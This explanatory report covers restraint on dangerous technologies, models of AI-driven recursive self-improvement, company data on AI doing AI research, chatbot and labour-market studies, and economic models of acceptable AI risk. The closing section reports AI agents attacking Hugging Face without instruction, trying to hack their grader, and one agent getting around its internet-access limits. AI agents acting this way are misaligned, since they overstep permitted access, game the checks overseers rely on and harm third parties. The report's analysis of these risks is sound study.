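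The phase-out of ozone-destroying chemicals is the clearest success. Refrigerators and spray cans used chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, which don't burn and aren't poisonous. In 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that these gases would break down in the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later, governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, and the world has since ended about 99 per cent of its production and use of the chemicals the treaty covers. Scientists expect ozone over most of the world to recover to its 1980 level by about 2040, and over Antarctica by about 2066.

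Chemical companies could sell substitutes, and the protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so giving up the banned chemicals was often better for business than continuing to make them. Rich countries also helped poor ones pay for the change. Some cheating still occurred. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again soon after. Ellul could still have argued that the outcome partly supported his view, because many of the substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments had to agree in 2016 to reduce those too.

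Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, so the person's children can inherit the change. Dozens of countries forbid using it to start a pregnancy. In November 2018, journalists revealed that the Chinese scientist He Jiankui had edited embryos to make children resistant to HIV, and that twin girls had already been born. Several foreign scientists knew something of his plans, but nobody stopped him. A Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison.

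There was little medical reason for the experiment, because doctors could already prevent a father with HIV from infecting his child during conception. Most couples at risk of passing on an inherited disease can also have doctors test their embryos and choose a healthy one. Few families have therefore given up much because of the restraint. It would be harder to maintain if editing became safe and parents believed that it could make their children healthier or more intelligent than others. At least one American company raised money in 2025 to study how to make editing safe.

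Mirror life doesn't exist yet. Many of the molecules in living things come in only one of two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves. Mirror bacteria would consist of the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had hoped to create such cells, warned in the journal *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise them and that few natural predators could eat them. They might then spread through people, animals and plants. The scientists judged that mirror bacteria were at least ten years away, and recommended that nobody try to make them unless new evidence showed that it was safe.

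Scientists gave up relatively little by holding back. They can still make individual mirror molecules for medicines chemically, without making a living cell. Nobody has a finished product to sell, and no army depends on one. A secret project might be hard to detect once the methods become easier, but for now it would need rare skills and a lot of money. This case shows that researchers can object to an invention before it exists, though it is too recent to show whether the restraint will last.

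All four cases count against the claim that people can never refuse a powerful technology. But they are a biased sample, because people remember the cases where restraint at least partly worked. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons, then secretly ran the largest programme in history to make them. Its leaders thought the weapons were valuable, suspected that the Americans were cheating too, and knew that the treaty had no inspectors. Schmookler's argument is strongest under these conditions.

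How much cheating a ban can tolerate also matters. A small factory that makes CFCs illegally damages the ozone layer only slightly, and other countries have time to find it. With mirror bacteria, one violation might be enough to cause the disaster the ban was meant to prevent. If 200 laboratories could make them and each had a 99 per cent chance of not doing so, the chance that none would is only 13 per cent. That is a strong reason to stop the work while very few laboratories are close to being able to make them.

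## AI that speeds up AI research

Better chips helped engineers design the next chips, but people still did the research, and companies had to employ more and more researchers to keep up the pace. If AI systems could do research, a company could add researchers by buying computers, and one improvement to the software would make all of them more productive. AI companies already use their models to write code and monitor experiments. Economists and AI researchers disagree about whether progress could keep speeding up on its own if AI did the research.

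### Good's argument

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpassed the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of these activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this conclusion assumes the process can repeat, with each machine designing a better successor. Researchers now call such a process recursive self-improvement.

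But repeated improvement isn't enough for an explosion. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10 per cent better, which designs one that is 5 per cent better, and each later gain is half the one before. Every machine designs a better one, but none is ever more than about 21 per cent better than the first. Good skipped the question of how quickly improvements get harder to find. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) add in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that research could run short of something machines can't supply by thinking, such as computing power for experiments.

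### AI labour in Jones's equation

Jones's equation for research allows a more exact version of the argument:

dA/dt = c R^λ A^(1−β)

As before, c is a constant, R is the number of researchers, λ allows for duplicated work and β measures how quickly percentage improvements get harder. For AI, A can stand for the efficiency of the software, meaning how much work a system does with a given amount of computing power. If AI systems do all the research, the research force is computing power multiplied by efficiency, or CA. Replacing R with CA gives

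dA/dt = c C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With a fixed amount of computing power, this is the basic growth equation with r equal to 1 + λ − β. Progress therefore accelerates if λ is greater than β and slows down if λ is less than β. The table assumes that λ is 0.8 and that the first doubling of efficiency takes a year.

| β | Exponent on A | First three doublings, in months | Time to become about 1,000 times as efficient |
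|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 12, 9.7, 7.9 | 4.7 years |
| 1 | 0.8 | 12, 13.8, 15.8 | 20 years |

With β at 0.5, the formula gives infinite efficiency after 5.3 years. With β at 1, AI research never stops improving AI, but each doubling takes longer than the last. Estimates from other fields don't show which case is more likely. Bloom and colleagues put β at about 0.2 for chip density and 3 for the American economy, assuming that λ is 1. The same substitution would give an exponent of 1.8 with β at 0.2 and −1 with β at 3.

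Ord notes that this model describes an explosion of labour rather than of intelligence, since more efficient software lets a company run more copies of a system that is no cleverer than before. He considers it a lower bound in that respect, because the systems could also make themselves more intelligent. But the model also makes the generous assumption that doubling the amount of AI labour is as useful as doubling the number of researchers, even without more computing power for their experiments.

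### The time needed for one turn of the loop

In the basic growth equation, any exponent above 1 makes A reach infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that growth can be faster than exponential without this happening. If the speed of progress is A log A instead of a power of A, the growth rate keeps rising forever, but A is finite at every date.

The equation also treats feedback as continuous, although real loops take time. If a microphone is 30 metres from its loudspeaker, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel back, so the howl grows in small steps. In AI, the steps can be much longer, because researchers have to design, train and test a model before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the time for one turn of the loop the generation time.

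For example, suppose A starts at 1 and grows at a rate of A² per year. If the feedback is continuous, A becomes infinite after one year. If the feedback acts only once a year, A rises to 2, then 6, 42 and 1,806, and passes three million in the fifth year. With a fixed time between rounds of feedback, A stays finite at any date, because only a finite number of rounds can happen before then and each adds a finite amount.

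Growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the turns keep getting shorter. If the first turn takes six months and each one after it takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into a year, and even adding the same amount of progress each turn is enough to reach infinity. But the turns have to shorten quickly enough. If they take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, the total time grows without limit.

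In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a loop that would meet this condition. Suppose AIs doing research take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast themselves, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes six months. If this pattern continues, speed becomes infinite four years after the start. Ord objects that each doubling has needed more research than the last, and that a company can't build a new chip factory in an arbitrarily short time.

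Ord expects every useful self-improvement loop to take some minimum time. An AI system can rewrite the software that connects it to its tools in seconds, but it will soon run out of worthwhile changes if the model stays the same. Training a new model with better methods takes months, and developing a new way of printing chips can take decades. He therefore thinks growth might accelerate while AI replaces slow human work, settle at a much faster exponential rate, and finally level off as the systems approach some limit.

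This is a good reason to doubt forecasts of a mathematical singularity, but it is only weak evidence that we are safe. If AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, the world would get a decade of progress every year, which Ord says could also be dangerous.

His analysis also implies that the process would be hard to recognise from data. Growth rates of 10, 20 and 30 per cent in successive months would look like the start of a hyperbola, but growth could continue in that pattern forever without reaching infinity. Some measures could also become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. For example, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a system can complete at a given success rate. If a system stopped making mistakes on this type of task, its score would be infinite, though it might still be poor at learning or invention.

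### The 15 per cent threshold

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure how strong the loop is now. The term "recursive self-improvement" is used in several ways, so they focus on what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or computing power.

They treat the loop as a chain of elasticities, which multiply. Suppose a 1 per cent rise in efficiency raises a model's capability by 2 per cent, and each 1 per cent rise in capability raises the speed of research by 0.3 per cent. A 1 per cent rise in efficiency then comes back as a 0.6 per cent rise in the speed of research. In the version they apply to data, acceleration sustains itself if

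return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

The first term is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and research effort both seem to have roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues set the term to 1. This means research effort must double every time efficiency doubles, or progress slows.

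They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many different tests of AI models. They estimate that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. For progress to continue without outside help, those 4.5 points must be enough to double research effort, so each point must raise it by about 15 per cent.

The actual figure is hard to find. Engineers at the AI company Anthropic said in a survey that its model Claude made them about four times as productive. The benefit was probably close to zero in February 2025, and Anthropic's models had gained 16 points since then, which works out at a productivity gain of 9 per cent a point. At that rate, doubling efficiency would raise research effort by less than half, so the loop would be too weak to sustain acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably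 overestimated the benefit, which would make the loop weaker still.

They call the calculation very rough, and other plausible assumptions can reverse the result. The first row below shows their calculation, and each of the other rows changes one assumption.

| Assumption | Gain needed per point | Estimated gain per point |
|---|---|---|
| Original calculation | 15% | 9% |
| AI makes engineers twice as productive, not four times | 15% | 4% |
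| The whole fourfold gain came in the last 8 of the 16 points | 15% | 19% |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year, not threefold | 7% | 9% |

The last three rows are not equally likely, but each has some support. In a METR survey, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think the benefit per point has been increasing, and they cite one estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year. So the loop was probably not self-sustaining in mid-2026, but it may not have been far from it.

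Forecasters disagree too. In a survey METR published in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that growth in effective computing power (computing power multiplied by efficiency) would triple by 2029, while people with a strong forecasting record gave 8 per cent. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. But such a system would not necessarily sustain acceleration, for the reasons Good overlooked.

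### Shortages of people, computing power and data

Even a loop that passes the threshold could weaken later. If AI can write code but can't judge which ideas are worth testing, the human researchers who choose the experiments become the bottleneck. Computing power could be another. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used only 10 per cent of its research and development computing power in 2024 for final training runs. Most of the rest went to experiments, and even a million AI researchers might discover very little without computers to run experiments on.

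Some improvements also work only in larger models. Researchers studying past progress usually attribute to better methods any gain that more computing power doesn't explain. But if those methods helped mainly because models were growing, AI researchers who invented new methods without more computing power would achieve less than these estimates suggest. Data could also run short, though AI systems might learn to produce some of what they need.

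Progress may also come in spurts. Suppose training has two stages that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI is good at improving only the second. Even if AI reduced the computing power needed for that stage to zero, training would still need half as much as before. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall until AI could improve the first stage too.

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve AI software, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. A computer can quickly check whether a program runs faster or a proof is correct, so AI systems can practise such tasks millions of times. Checking whether a business plan was wise is much harder. The loop could therefore make AI systems remarkably good at programming and mathematics while progress in other work remained slow. However, skills can spread, since a narrow system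 might discover a better method of learning that helps with everything else.

### What the companies measure

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes Anthropic's attempt to measure how much of its research Claude does. The company uses a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, Claude "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1 per cent of the work in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August. It had not reached AL5 in any area Anthropic measured.

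This is a large change in who does the work, but it doesn't measure how fast research is going. If AI made a quarter of the work instantaneous and the rest took as long as before, research would be only a third faster. The speedup would be much smaller if Claude led the quicker tasks or people spent a long time checking its results. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes other problems that Anthropic acknowledges, including the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to judge work done by AI.

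In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps) were doing 3.1 days' work for every day that people worked. But people had intervened in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and they still set priorities and decided which results to pursue. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called at the same time for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

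The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives estimates of how often agents succeed on their own.

| Type of task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

An "intern" that fails most day-long tasks without help is less impressive than the name suggests, although OpenAI's definition allows for human direction. Agents succeeded in 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's own warning that the tasks researchers chose to give the agents changed, so some of the improvement since March may not be real.

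In the same article, researchers named central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI released in September, and credited them all to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some researchers working on the first stage of training said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding assistant. One said his main idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in two other areas, including safety monitoring, still credited people with every idea.

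In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that data like OpenAI's should replace forecasts based on tests. He finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents could handle with an 80 per cent success rate grew much more slowly between June and October than those forecasts implied. Test designers tend to choose tidy tasks that a computer can mark, while real research is full of unclear instructions and unreliable tools. Naam is probably right that the tests exaggerate what agents can do at work. But four months is a short period, and a system that is unreliable by itself can still save a researcher a lot of time.

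The best check is whether models are improving faster. OpenAI's agents worked about 11 times as much per researcher in October as in May. Yet *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, gives figures for progress that are only modestly faster: the best models had gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's version of the Epoch index, compared with 14 points a year since late 2024 by Epoch's own figures. The two calculations aren't quite comparable, and models released in the autumn partly reflect research from before the surge in agents' work. Still, progress had so far sped up far less than the agents' work had grown, as one would expect if other inputs were holding research back.

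Independent checks are only beginning. METR's staff examined how AI affected research at Anthropic from August to October 2026, with unusually wide access to internal data. According to a German translation of their report in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, Anthropic removed much of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Outsiders therefore have to rely on METR's judgement more than METR thinks ideal.

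### Revenue, computing power and explosive growth

Better models can also speed up AI progress by bringing in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data to improve the next models. This loop can work even if AI does none of the research. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, and that the world's AI computing capacity has grown slightly faster. For now, though, investors fund most of the companies' spending, so the loop depends partly on what investors expect.

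Cunningham and colleagues show that, under simple assumptions, the strengths of the two loops add up. If the AI research loop has a strength of 0.6 and the revenue loop has a strength of 0.5, neither could sustain acceleration alone, but together they could. The revenue loop is slower, because companies have to build data centres and power stations. Local opposition can delay it further, and led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

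AI can't keep expanding at its present speed for long unless the economy also grows much faster. If companies spent 0.5 per cent of world output on AI computing and tripled the amount every year, after five years they would need more than the whole world produces. Cheaper chips would let computing power grow for longer on the same budget, but eventually AI would have to make the world much richer to pay for its expansion.

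Some economists think AI could cause explosive growth, which Tom Davidson defined in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy as a rise in world output of more than 30 per cent a year, fast enough to double it in under three years. The main argument is that AI could restore the feedback in Kremer's and Roodman's models, which broke down when richer people chose to have fewer children. If AI systems and robots could do every job, people could use extra output to build more workers, and output would again increase all its own inputs.

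The main objection is that some essential work may be hard to automate. In 2017, the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on the essential things it can't easily improve. If design makes up a fifth of the cost of a house, making design free lowers the total cost by only a fifth. Crops also take months to grow, and doctors must wait to see whether a new drug is safe. Governments or voters may forbid some uses of AI, and customers may prefer a human nurse or teacher.

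There is little sign of explosive growth so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten said AI had had no effect on productivity or employment at their firms over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by only 1.4 per cent over the next three. The survey is good evidence about AI that helps with some tasks, but it doesn't test the argument, which is about AI that can do nearly all of them.

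A few tasks that AI can never do would not necessarily prevent a period of explosive growth. Suppose people now spend 1 per cent of their working time on such tasks. If everyone moved to them full-time, people could do 100 times as much of them, so output could rise up to 100-fold before those tasks limited it. At 30 per cent growth a year, that would take about 18 years. If the share were 50 per cent, output could only double, which would take less than three years at the same rate.

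## AI's effects so far, and whether past gains are a guide to its risks

AI has done little to speed up economic growth so far, but hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, and researchers have begun to measure how this affects their loneliness and work. Most of the measured effects are small or limited to particular groups. People disagree more about much more capable systems. There is no direct evidence about those systems, so the arguments rely on the history of earlier technologies.

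### Trials of chatbots and loneliness

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reports a trial in which 981 adults used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to type, talk to a neutral voice or talk to a more engaging one, and to have conversations that were personal, impersonal or on any topic. They registered their main questions in advance and measured loneliness on a scale from 1 to 4.

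*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports that people used a chatbot for about five minutes a day on average. Those who spoke to it were at first less lonely and less emotionally dependent on it than those who typed, but this advantage shrank among heavy users. Personal conversations led to slightly more loneliness than open-ended ones, but less dependence. Whatever the type of conversation, people who used the chatbot more were lonelier and spent less time with others.

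That last result is weak evidence of harm, because the researchers assigned the type of conversation but not the amount of use. Lonely people may talk to chatbots more. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) points out that changes over the month may therefore have reflected population-wide trends.

The companion study did include such a group. For 21 days, 183 people spent ten minutes a day either chatting with a companion chatbot or playing word games. Using the chatbot made no significant difference to people's social lives overall. Users who saw the chatbot as more human reported larger effects on their relationships, but they were also more eager for social contact to begin with. A trial this small could easily miss an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, which is more than three times the effect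 of leaving Facebook.

In *Neural Steering Vectors Reveal Dose and Exposure-Dependent Impacts of Human-AI Relationships* (2025), Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues describe much larger trials, with 3,532 people, in which they varied how strongly the AI sought a relationship with the user. They found that over four weeks people enjoyed the relationship-seeking AI less but became more attached to it. A month of use brought no detectable benefit to their psychological or social health. Social media has a similar gap between how much people use it and how much good it does them.

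None of these trials can rule out rare, severe harm. If a chatbot caused a serious crisis in one user in 100,000, a trial with 3,500 people would probably include no such case, but 500 million users would include 5,000 cases.

### Young workers and their first jobs

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used the payroll records of millions of American workers to compare occupations that AI could affect a great deal, such as software development, with those it could affect less. The November 2025 version reports that, after allowing for changes that affected whole firms, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 16 per cent since late 2022 relative to the least exposed. Older workers in the same occupations had no such decline.

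In *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic ranked occupations by their exposure to AI, based partly on what people used Claude to do. Using a national household survey, they found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers. But the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 started jobs in exposed occupations was about 14 per cent lower than in 2022, though this result was barely statistically significant. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas also reported in January 2026 that young people's employment had fallen in exposed occupations, mainly because fewer newcomers found jobs, not because of layoffs.

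In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 AI-exposed occupations in Denmark to government records of pay and hours. They found that large language models had almost no effect on either up to 2024, and ruled out average effects larger than 1 per cent.

These results conflict less than they seem to. If a tenth of the workers in an occupation are under 26 and their number falls by 16 per cent, that alone cuts total employment by only 1.6 per cent, which a survey can miss. And a graduate who gives up looking for work and returns to university doesn't count as unemployed. The cause of the decline is less certain. American interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies that had hired too many people during the pandemic cut back before most of them used AI much. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues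 found a similar pattern outside technology companies, so these cuts are less likely to explain the whole decline. If AI is the cause, the losses fall mostly on people who never get a first job, much as handloom weaving shrank when young people stopped entering the trade.

People who keep their jobs may misjudge what AI does for them. The National's *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses need* (2026) cites a METR trial in which experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer on familiar projects when allowed to use early-2025 AI tools. The programmers thought the tools had made them faster. In February 2026 METR reported that newer tools probably did save time, but it couldn't say how much, partly because many programmers were no longer willing to do tasks without AI.

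### The argument from past progress

People feared railways, vaccines and electricity, and some new technologies did serious harm. Yet over the past two centuries, child deaths fell steeply and life expectancy more than doubled. Nobody could have listed the remedies in advance. People built sewers, limited factory hours and replaced the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer after they noticed each problem. Optimists make their strongest argument when they accept that AI will do harm. They argue that inventions which greatly increase what people can do have usually left them better off, that fear has been a poor guide to the exceptions, and that anyone who expects AI to be an exception must give a specific reason.

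Delaying AI can also harm people. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

One reason to doubt that past gains are a guide to AI's risks is that only survivors can look back. If a thousand civilisations each developed technologies with an even chance of destroying them, about 500 would survive, and historians in all 500 could truthfully report that no invention had ever wiped them out. Humanity's survival may therefore be poor evidence of how dangerous its inventions were.

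But this applies only to disasters that leave no survivors. If inventions often came close to killing everyone, some should have killed a tenth or a third of humanity, and the survivors would know. The nearest case is the arrival of European ships in the Americas. Alexander Koch and colleagues estimated in 2019 that the epidemics and violence that followed had killed about a tenth of the world's people by 1600. One such case in several centuries suggests that extreme disasters have been rare, though not that they are impossible. This argument is less reassuring if AI could go from minor accidents to one that kills everyone, with nothing in between.

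Past gains may also be a poor guide because ordinary people shared in them through bargaining power that AI could weaken. British employers had to compete for workers, and governments needed people to pay taxes and fight in wars, so people could bargain by striking or by refusing to pay or serve. Governments that live on oil revenue need their citizens less, and the political scientist Michael Ross has found that they tend to be less democratic. If AI did most of the work, all governments might need their citizens less.

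However, people can keep their rights after their labour is no longer needed. Pensioners do little paid work, yet rich democracies give them pensions and medical care because they vote and own property. Norway remained democratic after it found oil in 1969. But Norway already had strong institutions, and pensioners have children who work and who expect to grow old themselves. These examples make it plausible that people could keep their share if they secured it before losing their bargaining power.

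Institutions also had decades to adapt to earlier technologies. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that governments move slowly, while AI took only four years to go from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

The National replies that most organisations adopt AI slowly too. It reports that 88 per cent of those surveyed used AI for something in 2025, but that in almost every business function fewer than 10 per cent used AI agents. Generative AI accounted for only 5.7 per cent of American working hours in August 2025. Factories took a long time to reorganise around electric motors, and offices may also be slow to reorganise around AI. This is a good reason to expect AI to affect most jobs gradually. But slow adoption doesn't protect people from an agent that attacks their computers, because they can be attacked without adopting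 AI themselves.

AI that speeds up AI research might increase dangerous capabilities faster than safeguards. Ord expects this because safety research, careful discussion inside companies and society's ability to respond would not speed up as much. Larger jumps between models would give people less chance to learn from the harm done by weaker ones. A single AI with harmful goals could also corrupt its successors, and a leading company could pull so far ahead that nobody could check it. This feedback loop was probably too weak in mid-2026 to sustain acceleration by itself, but safeguards would need to be ready before it became strong enough.

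Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, replies that AI can provide the safeguards. The Business Times' *Nvidia CEO says he would cut off buyers who build unsafe AI* quotes him as saying that AI is the monitor, so "we should accelerate AI technology". Software can watch thousands of agents more closely than people can. But checking whether an AI has made a program faster is much easier than checking whether it has made a future system trustworthy, so AI may learn to speed up programs before it learns to make future systems trustworthy.

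### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025) developed the worry about labour into a complete argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. It doesn't require any AI to rebel. Each system could do exactly what its owner asks, and people could still lose control in the following steps:

1. AI becomes cheaper and better than people at almost all work, including management, art and public administration.
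2. Companies and states that still rely on people fall behind, so the others hand over more and more decisions to AI.
3. Wages become a small part of national income, and governments raise most of their money from AI companies. They also need fewer soldiers and officials, who might refuse an order.
4. Institutions then have less reason to serve people, and people have less power to make them do so. Losses in one area cause losses in others, as when rich companies influence both the law and what people read and watch.
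5. Eventually people can no longer reverse the change, and may be unable to secure even basic necessities.

The argument involves a positive feedback loop and a collective trap. A company gains an advantage by replacing its managers with AI, though everyone might prefer that no company did so.

AI companies openly aim to automate most work, so it would be odd for them to dismiss that possibility. The claim that institutions will then stop serving people is weaker. People would start out owning the companies and holding the votes, and they could use both while they still had them. They could also ask AI advisers whether they were losing influence. If AI raised output 20-fold and a tax gave ordinary people a tenth of it, their combined income would be twice the total income of everyone today, though they might have no power.

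Kulveit and colleagues reply that such generosity would put a state at a disadvantage, because rivals that spent less on their people could invest more in AI. How much this matters depends on the size of the disadvantage, as with other attempts at restraint. A state may survive for a long time if it gives up 1 per cent of its growth, but perhaps not if it gives up half. The claim that people could never recover is also uncertain, because people have often regained lost rights. But they usually did so through strikes, tax revolts or mutinies, none of which would work if nobody needed their labour.

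### Jones's limit on acceptable risk

Charles Jones, whose equation describes the rising cost of ideas, asked how much risk people should accept for growth. In the simple model in *The AI Dilemma* (2024), AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year, but each year of using it brings a 1 per cent chance that it kills everyone. People can stop at any time, keep what they have gained and face no further risk. They choose the number of years, T, that gives the highest value of

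e^(−δT) × u(c)

The first part is the chance of surviving, where δ is the yearly risk. The second part is the value of life at consumption c, which has grown at rate g by a factor of e^(gT).

Another year of AI is worth having if g exceeds δv, where v is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. Jones sets v at 6 for the United States today. A year of AI therefore brings a gain worth 10 per cent of a year's consumption and an expected loss worth 6 per cent, so people should start using it. As they get richer, extra consumption matters less to them relative to life, so v rises, and they should stop using AI when v reaches 10.

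How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. If consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much with γ at 1, a quarter as much with γ at 2 and an eighth as much with γ at 3. With γ at 1 and today's consumption set to 1, v is 6 + ln(c), which reaches 10 when consumption is 55 times as high. With γ at 2, v is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by 57 per cent.

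| γ | Years of using AI | Final consumption, compared with today | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2.4% |

So people who differ only in γ could disagree about whether to accept a one-in-three chance of extinction or stop within a few years. If the yearly risk were 2 per cent, they should all refuse to start, because the expected loss would be 12 per cent of a year's consumption.

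If γ is above 1, even infinite wealth justifies only a limited risk of extinction. With γ at 2, a life with infinite consumption is worth 7 if life today is worth 6, so people should accept at most a one-in-seven chance of extinction. With γ at 3, the limit is one in 13. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton puts the risk of catastrophe at 10 per cent or more, and the low end of that range falls between these two limits. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (Geo News, 2026) reports that Huang calls such figures unscientific, while Hinton replies that nobody can calculate the risk of a technology that has never existed. Both points are fair, but Hinton's also counts against Huang's confidence that the risk is close to zero.

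Longer lives justify taking much more risk than greater wealth does. Jones considers an AI that halves the yearly death rate from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. People with γ at 2 or 3 should then accept a single gamble with a risk of roughly 25 to 30 per cent, compared with a few per cent for faster growth alone, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra goods do. If people discount the future by 1 per cent a year, life is worth 1/(0.01 + 0.01), or 50 years, at the present death rate, and 1/(0.01 + 0.005), or about 67 years, at the lower one. A 75 per cent chance of the longer life is therefore worth about as much as the shorter life for certain.

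The model treats extinction as the death of everyone now alive. Anyone who also cares whether future generations exist should accept less risk. The model also fixes the yearly risk, although people can change it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the comparison with "grim cosmic dice" because the danger depends on how carefully companies train and test their systems. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones found that it was worth spending at least 1 per cent of national income each year on reducing the risk in most of the cases he considered, even when he gave no weight to future generations.

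### When faster growth could be safer

In Jones's simple model, a world that stops advancing is safe. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell instead assume that dangerous technologies already exist, so standing still is also risky. Suppose the world faces a 0.1 per cent risk of catastrophe every year until it develops good defences. If that takes 100 years, the total risk is 9.5 per cent. Doubling the speed of progress would shorten the period to 50 years and reduce the total risk to 4.9 per cent.

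Wealth may also increase spending on safety. As people get richer, further consumption matters less to them and the future is worth more, so they are willing to give up more for safety. Under a wide range of assumptions, the yearly risk first rises with technology and then falls, and faster growth makes the safer period arrive sooner.

The result depends on where the risk comes from. If each new invention carries a 5 per cent chance of disaster, inventing it sooner doesn't reduce that chance, and rushing may raise it by leaving less time for tests. Aschenbrenner and Trammell accept that bad enough policy or dangerous enough acceleration can reverse their conclusion. Their model suits risks that continue every year, such as nuclear weapons, better than one-time risks, such as training an AI system that might escape control. It also assumes that somebody can spend money on safety on everyone's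 behalf, which is hard for companies racing one another.

### Incidents and pauses in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. Amodei describes them as a "fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that graded them. The attack did little economic damage, but he worries that within six to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's own models have been involved in less serious incidents.

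OpenAI responded with a two-week pause in one kind of training for models it meant to release. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, the company used the time to strengthen its research systems and extend its monitoring, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. In September it again paused training of its most capable models, after an agent got around the limits on its internet access.

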